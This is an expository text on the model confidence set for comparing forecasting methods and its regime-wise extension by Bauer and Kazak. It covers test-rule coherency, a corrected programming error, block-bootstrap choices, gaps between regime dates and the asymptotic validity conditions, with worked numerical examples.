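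Both pairings meet the power and elimination conditions because standard errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while real differences in expected loss stay the same size. As long as a worse method remains, its ratio therefore grows without limit, but the best methods' ratios do not because those methods have no positive expected excess loss. The argument requires loss differentials to have a stable distribution and dependence that fades over time. Hansen and colleagues warn that it can fail when one model contains another and the estimation sample keeps growing. Using a rolling window, as in Giacomini and White's approach, avoids some of these problems.

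Because the statistics use only differences in loss, positive correlation between the methods' losses makes the methods easier to compare. If two losses each have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, their difference has variance $2(1-\rho)$, which is 2 when $\rho=0$ and 0.1 when $\rho=0.95$. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) reports a similar advantage in later work on model selection, where sets based on differences outperformed sets built from a separate confidence interval for each model's loss.

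### Matching the rule to the test

The theorem describes what happens in the limit. In a finite sample, a test may be right that the methods differ while the rule blames the wrong one. Hansen and colleagues therefore add a requirement, coherency:

$$P(\delta_{\mathcal M}=1,\ e_{\mathcal M}\in\mathcal M^*)\ \le\ P_0(\delta_{\mathcal M}=1).$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability when each loss differential has its mean subtracted, which makes the methods equally good. The probability of dropping a best method must not exceed the probability of a false rejection when all methods are equally good.

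Both pairings in the table are coherent. Each test rejects when the largest ratio exceeds a critical value, and the rule drops the method with that ratio. A best method is therefore dropped only if its ratio exceeds the critical value. Because its expected excess loss is zero or negative, this is no more likely than if all the methods were equally good.

Coherency leads to a finite-sample version of the theorem. Hansen and colleagues conclude that if the left-hand side above is at most $\alpha$, the set contains every best method with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the sample size. To prove this, they consider only the first step at which the rule picks a best method for elimination, since the procedure cannot eliminate one earlier.

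For this to work, the bound must hold at the step the procedure reaches, which depends on the data, so a bound for each group separately is not enough. Suppose A is best and B and C are worse. The final comparison may be between A and B in some samples and between A and C in others. If each comparison wrongly drops A with probability $\alpha$, and they do so in different samples, the total probability of dropping A is $2\alpha$. In large samples the problem disappears, because the probability of dropping A while a worse method remains tends to zero.

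Some powerful tests are not coherent with any simple elimination rule. A Wald test adds up squared differences, so many small differences can lead it to reject equal performance even if no single method is clearly bad. Hansen and colleagues compare this to a regression in which the variables are jointly significant but none is significant individually.

A researcher can use such a test in closed testing, a principle that Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976. It allows her to reject a hypothesis only after rejecting every combination of hypotheses that includes it. Before declaring that A and B differ, for example, she must also reject the hypothesis of equal performance for every larger group that contains them, such as A, B and C. Each test can use the full 5 percent level, because any false rejection requires rejecting the combination of all the true hypotheses, and a single test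 limits the chance of that error to 5 percent.

The model confidence set relies on the same reasoning, and the decisive hypothesis is that all the best methods perform equally well. But it needs far fewer tests. Twenty methods form more than a million groups of two or more, and the elimination rule leaves only one sequence of these groups to test.

### The programming error

Some of the results in the 2011 paper came from a test and an elimination rule that were not coherent with each other. Niels Aka, a master's student at the University of Regensburg, found the mistake in the source code while replicating the simulations. In *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"*, Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) explain that the program had used the minimum t-statistic, the smallest $t_{i\cdot}$, with the elimination rule for the maximum t-statistic. A very low minimum shows that some method is better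 than average, which is valid evidence that the methods differ, but it does not show which one to drop.

An extreme example shows the damage this can do. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is worse by 0.03. On each date, B's loss exceeds A's by a random amount $z$ with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and C's exceeds A's by almost exactly $0.03-z$. The random parts nearly cancel in the average loss of the three methods, so A's loss is 0.01 below that average with hardly any noise, and the test based on the minimum t-statistic rejects almost every time. The rule then drops whichever of B and C looks worse. With 100 independent forecasts, that is B about 44 percent of the time, even though B is one of the best methods. With the maximum t-statistic, the first step would drop B only about 1 percent of the time.

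The error affected the paper's main simulations and its application to inflation forecasts. It did not affect the regression simulation described above or an application to interest-rate rules, which both used the range statistic.

In the original main simulations, with 250 observations and constant volatility, the nominal 90 percent sets contained all 100 equally good methods 87 to 88 percent of the time. In another design, one method was best, and the other 99 had expected losses spread evenly up to 0.63 standard deviations above that method's expected loss. The sets contained 32 methods on average when losses were uncorrelated and 8 when their correlation was 0.95. These results come from the faulty pairing, so they are not evidence about either recommended procedure.

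Hansen and colleagues repeated the work with the correct pairings and found that the maximum t-statistic was conservative and gave relatively large sets. They recommend the range statistic, which gave smaller sets with proper coverage.

Barde (2015), in *A fast algorithm for finding the confidence set of large collections*, described another mismatch, in which a popular Matlab toolbox combined the range statistic with the elimination rule for the maximum t-statistic. He found that this made little difference to power, but coherency protects coverage, and the proof of coherency for matched pairs does not extend to this combination. Researchers who publish a confidence set should therefore report both the statistic and the rule.

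### A p-value for each method

The set depends on the chosen level $\alpha$. To show the result for every level at once, Hansen and colleagues give each method a p-value, equal to the largest p-value among all the tests up to and including the one that would drop it. Their illustration begins as follows:

| Order of elimination | p-value of the test | p-value of the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.01 |
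| 2nd | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3rd | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4th | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5th | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 6th | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 7th | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 8th | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A method belongs to the set at level $\alpha$ exactly when its p-value is at least $\alpha$. At the 5 percent level, the procedure drops the first four methods and stops at the fifth. The sixth also stays, even though its own test has a p-value of 0.04, because the procedure stops before reaching that test. At the 10 percent level, it drops the first six. The last remaining method always has a p-value of 1.

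These p-values are not probabilities that a method is best. A value of 0.25 does not mean that a method has a one-in-four chance of being among the best, and a value of 1 means only that the method remained after all the others were eliminated in this sample.

### What a large set means

A small set means the data were informative enough to rule out most candidates, and a large set usually means they were not. A large set does not show that the methods in it are equally good, for the same reason that a failure to reject in a Diebold-Mariano test does not show that two methods are equally good.

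The inflation application shows roughly how much the methods left in a set can differ, although its exact sets come from the faulty program. Hansen and colleagues compared 19 forecasts of US consumer price inflation. The 75 percent set contained seven of them for 1970 to 1983, when inflation was volatile, and 18 for 1984 to 1996, when it was calmer. The root mean squared errors of those 18 ranged from 1.207 to 1.704, so the worst method's mean squared error was about twice the best's.

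A method can stay in the set because its losses are noisy, so membership does not prove quality, though researchers sometimes treat it as if it does. Suppose one method's average loss exceeds the best by 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4, and another's exceeds it by 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03. The first gap is 1.25 standard errors and the second is 3.3, so the evidence against the second method is stronger. The procedure may well keep the first method and drop the second, even though the first did much worse in the sample.

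The confidence level applies to the set as a whole, not to each method in it. A 95 percent set with 12 methods may contain one best method and 11 worse ones. "Best" means best among the candidates, so if every candidate is poor, the set will contain the least poor of them.

It is especially hard to tell which forecasts of rare losses are more accurate. Bauer simulated returns with fat tails and changing volatility, and compared two methods of forecasting the threshold that returns fall below on 1 percent of days. One method used the correct distribution, while the other assumed normal shocks, so its thresholds were too close to zero. With 251 days of forecasts, a 5 percent Diebold-Mariano test favoured the correct method in only 0.5 percent of samples and the other in 10.1 percent. With 2,500 days, the figures were 8.6 and 0.8 percent.

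This happens because the loss function gives the more cautious forecast a slightly larger loss on any day when the return stays above both thresholds. The correct method does better only on very bad days, and there are about two or three of these a year. If a sample happens to have fewer, the wrong method looks better almost every day and the difference in loss varies little, so the estimated standard error is also too small.

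With two methods, the confidence set reports the result of this test. A nominal 95 percent set would therefore have excluded the better method in about 10 percent of one-year samples, although in theory it should almost never exclude a unique best method once the sample is large enough. An earlier version, *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts with the Model Confidence Set* (Bauer, 2024), found that the procedure kept the best method more often than the stated confidence level in most settings, but eliminated few inferior methods even with up to four years of forecasts.

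A forecaster who must choose one method from a large set needs another criterion, such as cost or simplicity. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* describes a proposal by Lei (2020) to select the simplest model in the set. This is a reasonable way to choose among methods that the data cannot distinguish, but the confidence level does not apply to the method chosen.

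### Faster and smaller sets

Recent work has made the procedure faster and suggested more powerful alternatives for some kinds of data. In *Large-scale model comparison with fast model confidence sets*, Barde (2025) reverses the usual order of computation by starting with two methods and adding the others one at a time, updating the rankings and p-values with each addition. He proves that the result is equivalent to elimination with the range statistic. Computing time grows with the square of the number of methods instead of the cube, so he could compare 4,800 volatility models.

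Most users do not need this speed. In the 200 most cited applications, the median number of methods was 11. These users may benefit more from being able to add a new method later without repeating the whole comparison.

Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, take a different approach to finding the smallest of several means. They split the data in half and, for each method, use one half to select its strongest rival and the other to test whether the method is worse than that rival. The confidence set consists of the methods not found to be worse. Because the test data were not used to select the rival, an ordinary one-sided critical value of 1.645 is enough, however many methods there are.

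This can increase power considerably. Halving the sample raises the standard error by a factor of about 1.41, so a difference has to exceed $1.645\times1.41=2.33$ full-sample standard errors, compared with 3.54 for the first step with the range statistic in the earlier example with 20 methods. Kim and Ramdas also prove that, up to a constant factor, no valid method of this kind can reliably detect smaller differences.

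Kim and Ramdas's main guarantee is weaker than that of the model confidence set. Their set contains each best method with probability at least 95 percent, whereas the model confidence set aims to contain all the best methods at once with that probability. If two methods tie for best, their set can miss at least one of them up to 10 percent of the time. Kim and Ramdas criticize the model confidence set as slow and often very wide, but some of that width comes from its stronger guarantee. They also offer a modified version of their procedure that covers all the best methods at once.

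The larger obstacle for economic forecasts is that the theory assumes independent observations, while loss differentials on neighbouring dates are often correlated. Splitting the sample is also a problem in a rare regime, because 100 crisis days would leave only 50 for the test.

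## Building a separate confidence set for each regime

Bauer and Kazak's conditional method confidence set applies the model confidence set to one regime at a time. The forecaster sorts the forecast dates by regime and runs the elimination procedure separately on each group, so a method that fails in crises can drop out of the crisis set but stay in the calm one. Sorting is the only new step, but it leaves fewer dates for each comparison and gaps between the dates in each group.

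### The algorithm

Let $L_{i,t}$ be the loss of method $i$'s forecast made on date $t$, and $S_t$ the regime on that date. The forecaster chooses a test level $\alpha$, a block length $w$ and a number of resamples $R$. She then takes the following steps for each regime $l$.

1. Collect the dates with $S_t=l$. Let $n^l$ be their number, and renumber them $\tau=1,\dots,n^l$ in calendar order. The losses $L_{i,\tau}$ form a matrix with one row per method and one column per date.
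2. Pick a starting date at random from $1,\dots,n^l$ and take $w$ consecutive dates from there, going back to date 1 after date $n^l$. Repeat with new starting dates until there are $n^l$ dates, cutting the last block short if necessary. Draw $R$ such resamples and store them.
3. For each method, compute the mean loss $\bar L_i$ over the regime's dates, the mean loss $\bar L^*_{r,i}$ in each resample $r$, and the deviation $\zeta_{r,i}=\bar L^*_{r,i}-\bar L_i$.
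4. Let $\mathcal M$ be the group of methods not yet dropped, which at first is all of them, and let $m$ be their number. For each method in $\mathcal M$, compute the excess loss over the group average and the matching deviation in each resample:
$$\bar d_{i\cdot}=\bar L_i-\frac1m\sum_{j\in\mathcal M}\bar L_j,\qquad \eta_{r,i}=\zeta_{r,i}-\frac1m\sum_{j\in\mathcal M}\zeta_{r,j}.$$
5. Estimate the variance of each excess loss and form the t-statistics:
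$$v_i=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\eta_{r,i}^2,\qquad t_i=\frac{\bar d_{i\cdot}}{\sqrt{v_i}},\qquad T_{\max}=\max_{i\in\mathcal M}t_i.$$
6. Compute $T^*_r=\max_{i\in\mathcal M}\eta_{r,i}/\sqrt{v_i}$ for each resample. The p-value is the share of resamples in which $T^*_r$ exceeds $T_{\max}$.
7. If the p-value is below $\alpha$, drop the method with the largest $t_i$ and return to step 4. Otherwise stop. The methods still in $\mathcal M$ are the confidence set for regime $l$. If only one method remains, stop there too.

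Every resample uses the same dates for all methods. This preserves the correlation between their losses, which affects the critical value. Subtracting $\bar L_i$ in step 3 makes the methods equally good on average across resamples, so the values $T^*_r$ show how large the maximum tends to be by chance.

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010), in the *Appendix* to their paper on the model confidence set, describe the same steps for a single sample. They store the resamples because every round of elimination must use the same ones. Only the means and deviations from step 3 must stay in memory, so later rounds take very little computation.

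The original papers contain two misprints that affect anyone coding from them. In the appendix to Bauer and Kazak's preprint, the formula for $t_i$ divides by $v_i$ instead of its square root, although the formula for the resampled statistics uses the root. In Hansen and colleagues' appendix, the inequality in the p-value is reversed, so strong evidence against a method would give a p-value near one. The steps above use the correct forms.

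### Three methods, two regimes

Suppose the losses of methods A, B and C are independent across methods and dates, with a standard deviation of 1 within each regime. Their mean losses in the sample are as follows.

| | Dates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 400 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Crisis | 100 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| All dates | 500 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.27 |

On calm dates the group average is 1.083, so C's excess loss is 0.117. That excess is two thirds of C's own loss minus one third of each of the other two losses, so its variance on a single date is $(2/3)^2+2\times(1/3)^2=2/3$. The standard error over 400 dates is therefore $\sqrt{(2/3)/400}=0.041$, and C's t-statistic is $0.117/0.041=2.86$.

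The excess losses of three such methods sum to zero, so two of them are almost never both large and positive. The chance that the maximum exceeds a high value is therefore close to three times the chance for one method. This allows each method a tail probability of 1.67 percent, which gives a critical value of about 2.13. C's statistic is larger, so C is removed from the set.

With A and B left, the group average is 1.025 and B's excess loss is 0.025. The standard error is $\sqrt{(1/2)/400}=0.035$, which gives a t-statistic of 0.71. With only two methods, the excess losses are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the maximum t-statistic is the absolute value of either one, and the critical value is 1.96. Because 0.71 is below 1.96, the procedure stops with {A, B}.

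The next table repeats the calculation for the crisis dates and for all dates together.

| Dates | Round | $t_A$ | $t_B$ | $t_C$ | Critical value | p-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | −2.04 | −0.82 | 2.86 | 2.13 | 0.006 | Drop C |
| Calm | 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 | | 1.96 | 0.48 | Stop with {A, B} |
| Crisis | 1 | 3.88 | −2.25 | −1.63 | 2.13 | 0.0002 | Drop A |
| Crisis | 2 | | −0.35 | 0.35 | 1.96 | 0.72 | Stop with {B, C} |
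| All | 1 | −0.09 | −1.73 | 1.83 | 2.13 | 0.10 | Stop with {A, B, C} |

In a crisis, A's excess loss is 0.317 with a standard error of 0.082, so a quarter of the dates is enough to rule it out. The pooled test has the most data but drops nothing, because C's excess loss of 0.117 on calm dates is partly offset by its advantage of 0.133 on crisis dates, and A's large crisis losses are almost offset by its good record on calm dates. The test statistic of 1.83 uses the within-regime standard deviation. Including the shift in means between regimes in the standard error would give 1.81.

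Without the square root, C's statistic on calm dates in this example would be 70 instead of 2.86, but the procedure would drop C from the calm set either way. In the second round, the statistics would be 20 on calm dates and 5 on crisis dates, so the procedure would also drop B from the calm set and C from the crisis set. Each set would then contain only one method, even though the differences behind these second-round eliminations are well within one standard error.

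### How long the blocks should be

In the example the losses are independent over time, so blocks of one date would do. Real losses are usually correlated from one date to the next, and the blocks have to be long enough to carry that correlation into the resamples. When $w$ divides $n^l$ and there are many resamples, the bootstrap variance is

$$v_i\approx\frac{1}{n^l}\Bigl[\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{w-1}\Bigl(1-\frac jw\Bigr)\hat\gamma_j\Bigr],$$

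where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the sample covariance between method $i$'s excess losses $j$ places apart, with the last date followed by the first. Covariances at $w$ places or more do not count, and those just below $w$ count for little.

Suppose the excess losses are correlated as in the earlier Diebold-Mariano example, by 0.5 between neighbouring dates and half as much with each further date, and that the 400 calm dates form one unbroken run. With the correct standard error, C's t-statistic falls to 1.65. The bootstrap approaches this value as the blocks get longer:

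| Block length | Standard error relative to independence | $t_C$ on calm dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.71 |

With blocks of one or two dates the forecaster would drop C, and with blocks of five or more she would keep it.

Very long blocks are no safer. With 100 crisis dates and blocks of 20, each resample consists of only five blocks, so the variance estimate is erratic. If one block is as long as the sample, every resample contains each date exactly once, so all the resampled means are identical and the estimated variance is zero.

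For forecasts several days ahead, the forecast horizon is a natural minimum for the bootstrap block length. Forecasts of the ten-day return made on consecutive days share nine of their ten days, so their losses are correlated, and blocks shorter than ten days would miss part of this correlation. A rare regime may not have enough dates for blocks much longer than ten days.

Hansen and colleagues say that the best block length depends on how persistent the excess losses are, which is difficult to estimate when there are many methods. They advise trying several lengths and checking that the result does not change, and their inflation tables use 6, 9 and 12. The result does sometimes change. For one inflation series from 1970 to 1983, a no-change forecast had a p-value of 0.077 with blocks of 6, 0.174 with blocks of 9 and 0.109 with blocks of 12, so it was outside the 90 percent set with the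 shortest blocks and inside it with the other two. Those values come from the program with the mismatched elimination rule, but they give an idea of how much block length can matter.

Since the regimes differ in length and possibly in persistence, there is no reason to use the same $w$ for all of them.

### Blocks that cross a gap

Renumbering the dates closes the gaps between them. If a sample contains crises in 2008 and 2020, the last crisis day of 2008 is now followed immediately by the first crisis day of 2020, and a block can include days from both. If the 100 crisis dates come in ten episodes of ten days, a block of five crosses a gap whenever it starts in the last four days of an episode, which is 40 percent of the time. With two episodes of 50 days, it is 8 percent.

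Rho and Vogelsang (2018), in *Heteroskedasticity Autocorrelation Robust Inference in Time Series Regressions with Missing Data*, studied standard errors for time series with missing dates. They compared closing the gaps, which treats the observations on either side as adjacent, with filling the gaps with zeros, which keeps every observation at its true distance from the others. They had expected closing the gaps to be a serious flaw, but found that it had a theoretical justification and worked better than they expected. When the missing dates are fixed in advance, the resulting test statistics have the same limiting distribution as with complete data.

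The reason is that closing gaps can only bring dates closer together. Dates that were near each other in the calendar stay near, so the variance formula still includes their covariance. It also includes some pairs that are years apart, but their true covariance is close to zero, so they add noise but almost nothing on average.

The gaps between the ten episodes of ten days do not make the bootstrap's estimate of the variance worse. Suppose the correlation halves with each date, as before, and the episodes are unrelated. The correct variance of the mean is then 2.6 times the variance under independence, and the bootstrap with blocks of five gives about 2.0 times. If the 100 dates were one unbroken run, the figures would be 3.0 and 2.2. In both cases, the bootstrap understates the variance by about a quarter or slightly less because the blocks are short.

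Datta and Du, in *Nonparametric HAC Estimation for Time Series Data with Missing Observations*, proved that closing the gaps and filling them with zeros both give consistent variance estimates. They note that researchers who use daily financial data routinely close gaps by treating Friday and Monday as neighbours. In their simulations, closing the gaps usually gave less bias but more variance. It did better in most cases, but filling with zeros did better in small samples with low autocorrelation, and a rare crisis regime can be such a sample. To imitate filling with zeros, a forecaster could subtract each method's mean excess loss for the regime from its excess losses on the regime's dates, put zeros on all other dates, and draw blocks from the whole calendar.

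These results apply to the bootstrap by analogy, because both papers study estimators that weight covariances directly. Datta and Du's estimator does, however, have the same declining weights as the formula above. Datta and Du also assume that the pattern of gaps is independent of the data. A regime split can violate this assumption, because the market falls that start a crisis also affect the forecast losses. Bauer and Kazak assume instead that dependence in the data and the regime indicator fades over time.

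A more basic problem is that all the dates in one episode may have something in common. If A did badly throughout 2008 because of some peculiarity of that crisis, its losses in the episode are related however far apart they are, and blocks of five or ten cannot capture this. A sample with two crises of 50 days each is then closer to two observations than to 100. The number of separate episodes is therefore worth reporting along with the number of dates.

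### Resamples, regimes and the loss function

Using more resamples only makes the estimated p-value more precise. If the exact p-value is 0.03, an estimate from 100 resamples will be 0.05 or higher about 18 percent of the time, and the test then keeps a method that it should remove. With 1,000 resamples this almost never happens. Hansen and colleagues used 1,000 in their simulations, while Bauer and Kazak used 100 in their application. The calculation is fast, so there is little reason to use fewer than several thousand when a p-value is close to the test level.

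Each additional regime leaves fewer dates for the others. With three methods and independent losses, as in the example, the test drops a method only if its excess loss exceeds 0.087 on 400 dates, 0.174 on 100 dates or 0.348 on 25 dates. Suppose the forecaster divided the crisis regime into four kinds of crisis with 25 dates each, and A had the same excess loss of 0.317 in all of them. Its t-statistic would fall from 3.88 to 1.94, and A would stay in all four confidence sets. A finer division is worth this loss of power only if the ranking of the methods differs between the parts.

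Many programs store each loss under the date of the outcome. In that case, the forecaster has to shift the regime series by the forecast horizon before sorting the losses by regime, so that each loss is matched with the regime on the forecast date.

The choice of loss function can reverse a ranking. Suppose one method always misses by 1, while another is exactly right nine times out of ten and misses by 3.5 the tenth time. The second method has the lower mean absolute loss, 0.35 against 1, but the higher mean squared loss, 1.23 against 1. The loss should match the quantity being forecast, with squared loss used for a mean and absolute loss for a median. Squared loss also gives great weight to a few extreme days, which in a short crisis sample can make the standard errors so large that the test eliminates no methods.

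Multiplying all the losses in a regime by the same number changes neither the t-statistics nor the set. So it does not matter that losses are larger in a crisis, and a bank could use a different loss function in each regime, such as one that penalizes underestimates of risk more heavily in a crisis. Averaging the losses across regimes would then be meaningless.

### Software

Any routine for the model confidence set can build a separate set for each regime if the user passes it the losses of one regime at a time. The Python library arch has such a routine, which takes a table with a row for each date and a column for each forecasting method. By default it uses 1,000 resamples, the range statistic, and a bootstrap with blocks of random length. To follow Bauer and Kazak, the user must set the "method" option to "max" and the "bootstrap" option to "circular". The default block length is the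 square root of the number of dates, which would be 20 for the calm dates in the example and 10 for the crisis dates. The documentation advises users to choose the length themselves.

The R package MCS, documented by Catania, also offers the maximum t-statistic. By default, it fits autoregressions to the differences in loss and sets the block length to the largest number of significant coefficients in any of them, with a minimum of three. After a regime split, these autoregressions, too, treat the dates on either side of a gap as consecutive.

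The range statistic gives the same sets in the example. On calm dates the largest pairwise ratio is 2.83, for C against A, and on crisis dates it is 3.54, for A against B. Both exceed the critical value of about 2.34, but the largest ratio on all dates together, 2.06, does not.

The procedure is recent. In June 2026, RePEc, an index of economics papers, listed Bauer and Kazak's work only as a preprint from May 2025.

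### Using the sets

On each new date, the forecaster observes the regime and looks up the confidence set for that regime. If she needs a single forecast, she can choose one method from the set or average the forecasts of all the methods in it.

If she chose the method with the lowest mean loss in each regime, she would use A on calm dates and B on crisis dates. Her average loss in the sample would be $0.8\times1.00+0.2\times1.50=1.10$, compared with 1.14 for using B throughout. This gain of 0.04 comes entirely from A's lead of 0.05 over B on calm dates, which is only 0.71 standard errors. To find out whether switching lowers the loss out of sample, she would have to build the sets from the losses known at each past date and evaluate the choices on later dates.

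Bauer and Kazak average the surviving forecasts with equal weights. With a convex loss, such as squared, absolute or linex loss, the average forecast never has a higher loss than the average of the individual losses, and its loss is often much lower. If two methods have the same mean squared error and their errors have a mean of zero and a correlation of 0.5, averaging them lowers the mean squared error by a quarter. But a small sample leaves poor methods in the set, and these count as much as the good ones. The average for the crisis regime may therefore include the most weak methods just when accuracy matters most. The set's confidence level does not apply to the average or to a single method chosen from the set.

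A risk manager who has to justify her models to a regulator may prefer to report the sets as they are. The p-value of each method, defined as for the model confidence set, is more informative than membership alone:

| Method | Calm (400 dates) | Crisis (100 dates) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.006 | 0.72 |

B is in both sets, so she could use it in both regimes instead of switching, which would help if switching is difficult or expensive, or if the regime is reported late or with error. But the overlap does not show that B is best in both regimes. On calm dates B's mean loss exceeds A's by 0.05, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.09 to 0.19, so B could be noticeably worse. Before choosing B, she should consider whether a disadvantage of 0.19 would matter to her.

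Overlap between the sets also does not show that the regimes are alike, because two short samples will produce large sets that overlap heavily even if the rankings are completely different.

If the two sets have no method in common, that is evidence that no single method is best in every regime. Confidence in this conclusion is lower than 95 percent, because each set can miss a best method 5 percent of the time, so at least one of them may miss one up to 10 percent of the time. Building each set at the 97.5 percent level brings the total back to 5 percent. In the example, this raises the critical values to about 2.39 for three methods and 2.24 for two, and both sets stay the same.

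## When the regime-wise sets are asymptotically valid

Bauer and Kazak prove that a regime's confidence set contains all of that regime's best methods with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in the limit as the regime's sample grows. The result depends on six assumptions about the data and the methods. One step of the proof is wrong as written, but a different argument reaches the same conclusion if the estimation window is rolling.

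### The assumptions

The data, including the regime, must be mixing, which means that events far apart in time are nearly independent. Let $A$ be any event that depends only on data up to date $t$, and $B$ any event that depends only on data from date $t+k$ onwards. The mixing coefficient

$$a(k)=\sup_{t,A,B}\bigl|P(A\cap B)-P(A)P(B)\bigr|$$

measures the strongest dependence across a gap of $k$ dates. Bauer and Kazak require it to shrink faster than $k^{-r/(r-2)}$ for some $r>2$, so that averages over long samples behave much like averages of independent data.

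Suppose instead that a coin toss before the sample begins decides whether method 1's expected loss is 0.1 above or 0.1 below method 2's on every later date. Before the toss, the expected differential is zero, so the methods are tied. But because the toss's influence never fades, the sample average settles at +0.1 or −0.1, and with enough data the test always rejects equality.

The loss differential must also have slightly more than $r$ finite moments, and therefore more than two. Otherwise a single extreme day can dominate the average, however long the sample. Suppose a bank compares two variance forecasts, $h_1$ and $h_2$, under squared loss, and uses the squared return $x^2$ as the outcome. The differential is

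$$(x^2-h_1)^2-(x^2-h_2)^2=h_1^2-h_2^2-2x^2(h_1-h_2),$$

so the return needs more than four finite moments. A Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom does not have them. With five degrees of freedom and bounded forecasts, the differential has just under 2.5 moments. Then $r$ must be below 2.5, and the mixing coefficient must shrink faster than $k^{-5}$, compared with $k^{-2}$ when $r=4$. In a typical GARCH model dependence fades exponentially, which is faster than any power, so the tails are more likely to cause trouble than the memory.

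The third assumption is that the average differential keeps some randomness. If two methods always make the same forecasts in calm times, their differential is always zero and the t-statistic is zero divided by zero. The assumption also fails if $d_t=u_t-u_{t-1}$ with independent $u_t$. Each differential is random, but the sum over $n$ dates is only $u_n-u_0$, so its variance does not keep growing with $n$ and the usual normal approximation fails.

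Bauer and Kazak assume that the loss differential between each pair of methods has positive variance, but this is too weak because their statistic uses each method's excess loss over the group average. Suppose there are three methods, where B's loss always exceeds A's by a random amount $z$ and C's always falls short of A's by the same $z$. Every pairwise differential is random, but A's loss always equals the group average, so A's t-statistic is undefined. The theorem therefore also needs the excess losses to have positive variance.

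The expected differential between two methods must also keep the same sign whenever a regime returns, as the definition of the regime's best methods requires. This condition is weaker than the strict stationarity that Hansen and colleagues assume. It also helps the test keep its correct size, because tied methods have an expected differential of zero on every date in the regime, so shifts in the mean cannot distort their standard errors.

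Even with a constant sign, the test can fail to detect an inferior method. Suppose a method's disadvantage is 1 on the first date in the regime, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on. After $n^l$ dates the disadvantages add up to roughly $\log n^l$, while the noise in the sum grows like $\sqrt{n^l}$, so the test never reliably detects the difference. The power result therefore requires the average disadvantage to stay above some positive number.

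Regimes must also keep recurring. Bauer and Kazak assume that each regime's probability stays above a fixed positive number on every date. A regime with a probability of 5 percent then supplies about 100 dates in 2,000 and 1,000 in 20,000, whereas a stress period that cannot return adds no dates as the sample grows. Their assumption is stricter than necessary, because a regime such as "December" has zero probability in June and still returns every year. Bauer and Kazak don't list recurrence among their theorem's conditions, but the theorem requires some form of it because its limit is taken as the regime's sample grows.

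Finally, the estimation window must be finite, as in Giacomini and White's theory, so that two methods continue to make different forecasts even when one model contains the other. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, give an example in which an expanding window makes a test of equal expected loss reject too often. The outcomes are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. After $t$ outcomes, one method forecasts their average and the other forecasts $t^{-1/2}$, so both have an expected squared loss of $1+1/t$. In the limit, a nominal 5 percent test based on the normal distribution rejects equality 15.8 percent of the time if the evaluation starts halfway through the sample, and 24.7 percent of the time if it starts after the first 5 percent of the sample.

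### From the central limit theorem to coverage

Take one regime $l$ with $n^l$ dates and a group of $m$ methods. Let $\bar d_i$ be method $i$'s average excess loss over the group average on those dates, and $\psi_i$ its expected value. The central limit theorem for mixing data gives

$$\sqrt{n^l}\,(\bar d_1-\psi_1,\dots,\bar d_m-\psi_m)\ \to\ N(0,\Omega).$$

Let $\omega_i^2$ be the $i$-th diagonal element of $\Omega$ and $\hat\omega_i^2$ a consistent estimate of it, meaning one that approaches the true value as the sample grows. The t-statistic has two parts:

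$$t_i=\frac{\sqrt{n^l}\,\bar d_i}{\hat\omega_i}=\frac{\sqrt{n^l}\,(\bar d_i-\psi_i)}{\hat\omega_i}+\frac{\sqrt{n^l}\,\psi_i}{\hat\omega_i}.$$

In large samples, the first part is approximately standard normal for each method, and $\Omega$ determines how these normal variables are correlated. If all the methods are equally good in the regime, every $\psi_i$ is zero and the second part disappears. The maximum t-statistic then converges to the maximum of correlated standard normal variables:

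$$T_{\max}\ \to\ \max_i \xi_i,\qquad \xi\sim N(0,\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation matrix implied by $\Omega$. A critical value that this maximum exceeds with probability $\alpha$ gives the test the right level in the limit.

If the methods are not equally good, at least one method has a positive $\psi_i$, because the $\psi_i$ sum to zero. That method's t-statistic grows like $\sqrt{n^l}$, so the test rejects with probability tending to one. A best method then has an expected loss below the group average, so its t-statistic tends to minus infinity. The rule drops the method with the largest statistic, so it drops an inferior method with probability tending to one.

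Suppose methods A, B and C have expected losses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 in a crisis, and every $\omega_i$ is 1. The group average is 1.2, so the expected excess losses are −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. With 100 crisis dates the t-statistics are centred on −2, −1 and 3, and with 400 dates on −4, −2 and 6. The procedure drops C first. B is also inferior, but its expected excess loss is negative while C remains. Bauer and Kazak's proof assumes that every inferior method has a positive expected excess loss, which is false for B. The conclusion still holds, because it requires only that some method has a positive expected excess loss and that no best method does. Once C is gone, B's expected excess loss is +0.05, and with enough data the procedure drops B as well.

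These results supply the level, power and elimination conditions of the model confidence set theorem, whose proof then applies within each regime:

$$\liminf_{n^l\to\infty}P\bigl(\mathcal M^{l,*}\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal M}^{\,l}\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad \lim_{n^l\to\infty}P\bigl(i\in\widehat{\mathcal M}^{\,l}\bigr)=0\ \text{ for every } i\notin\mathcal M^{l,*}.$$

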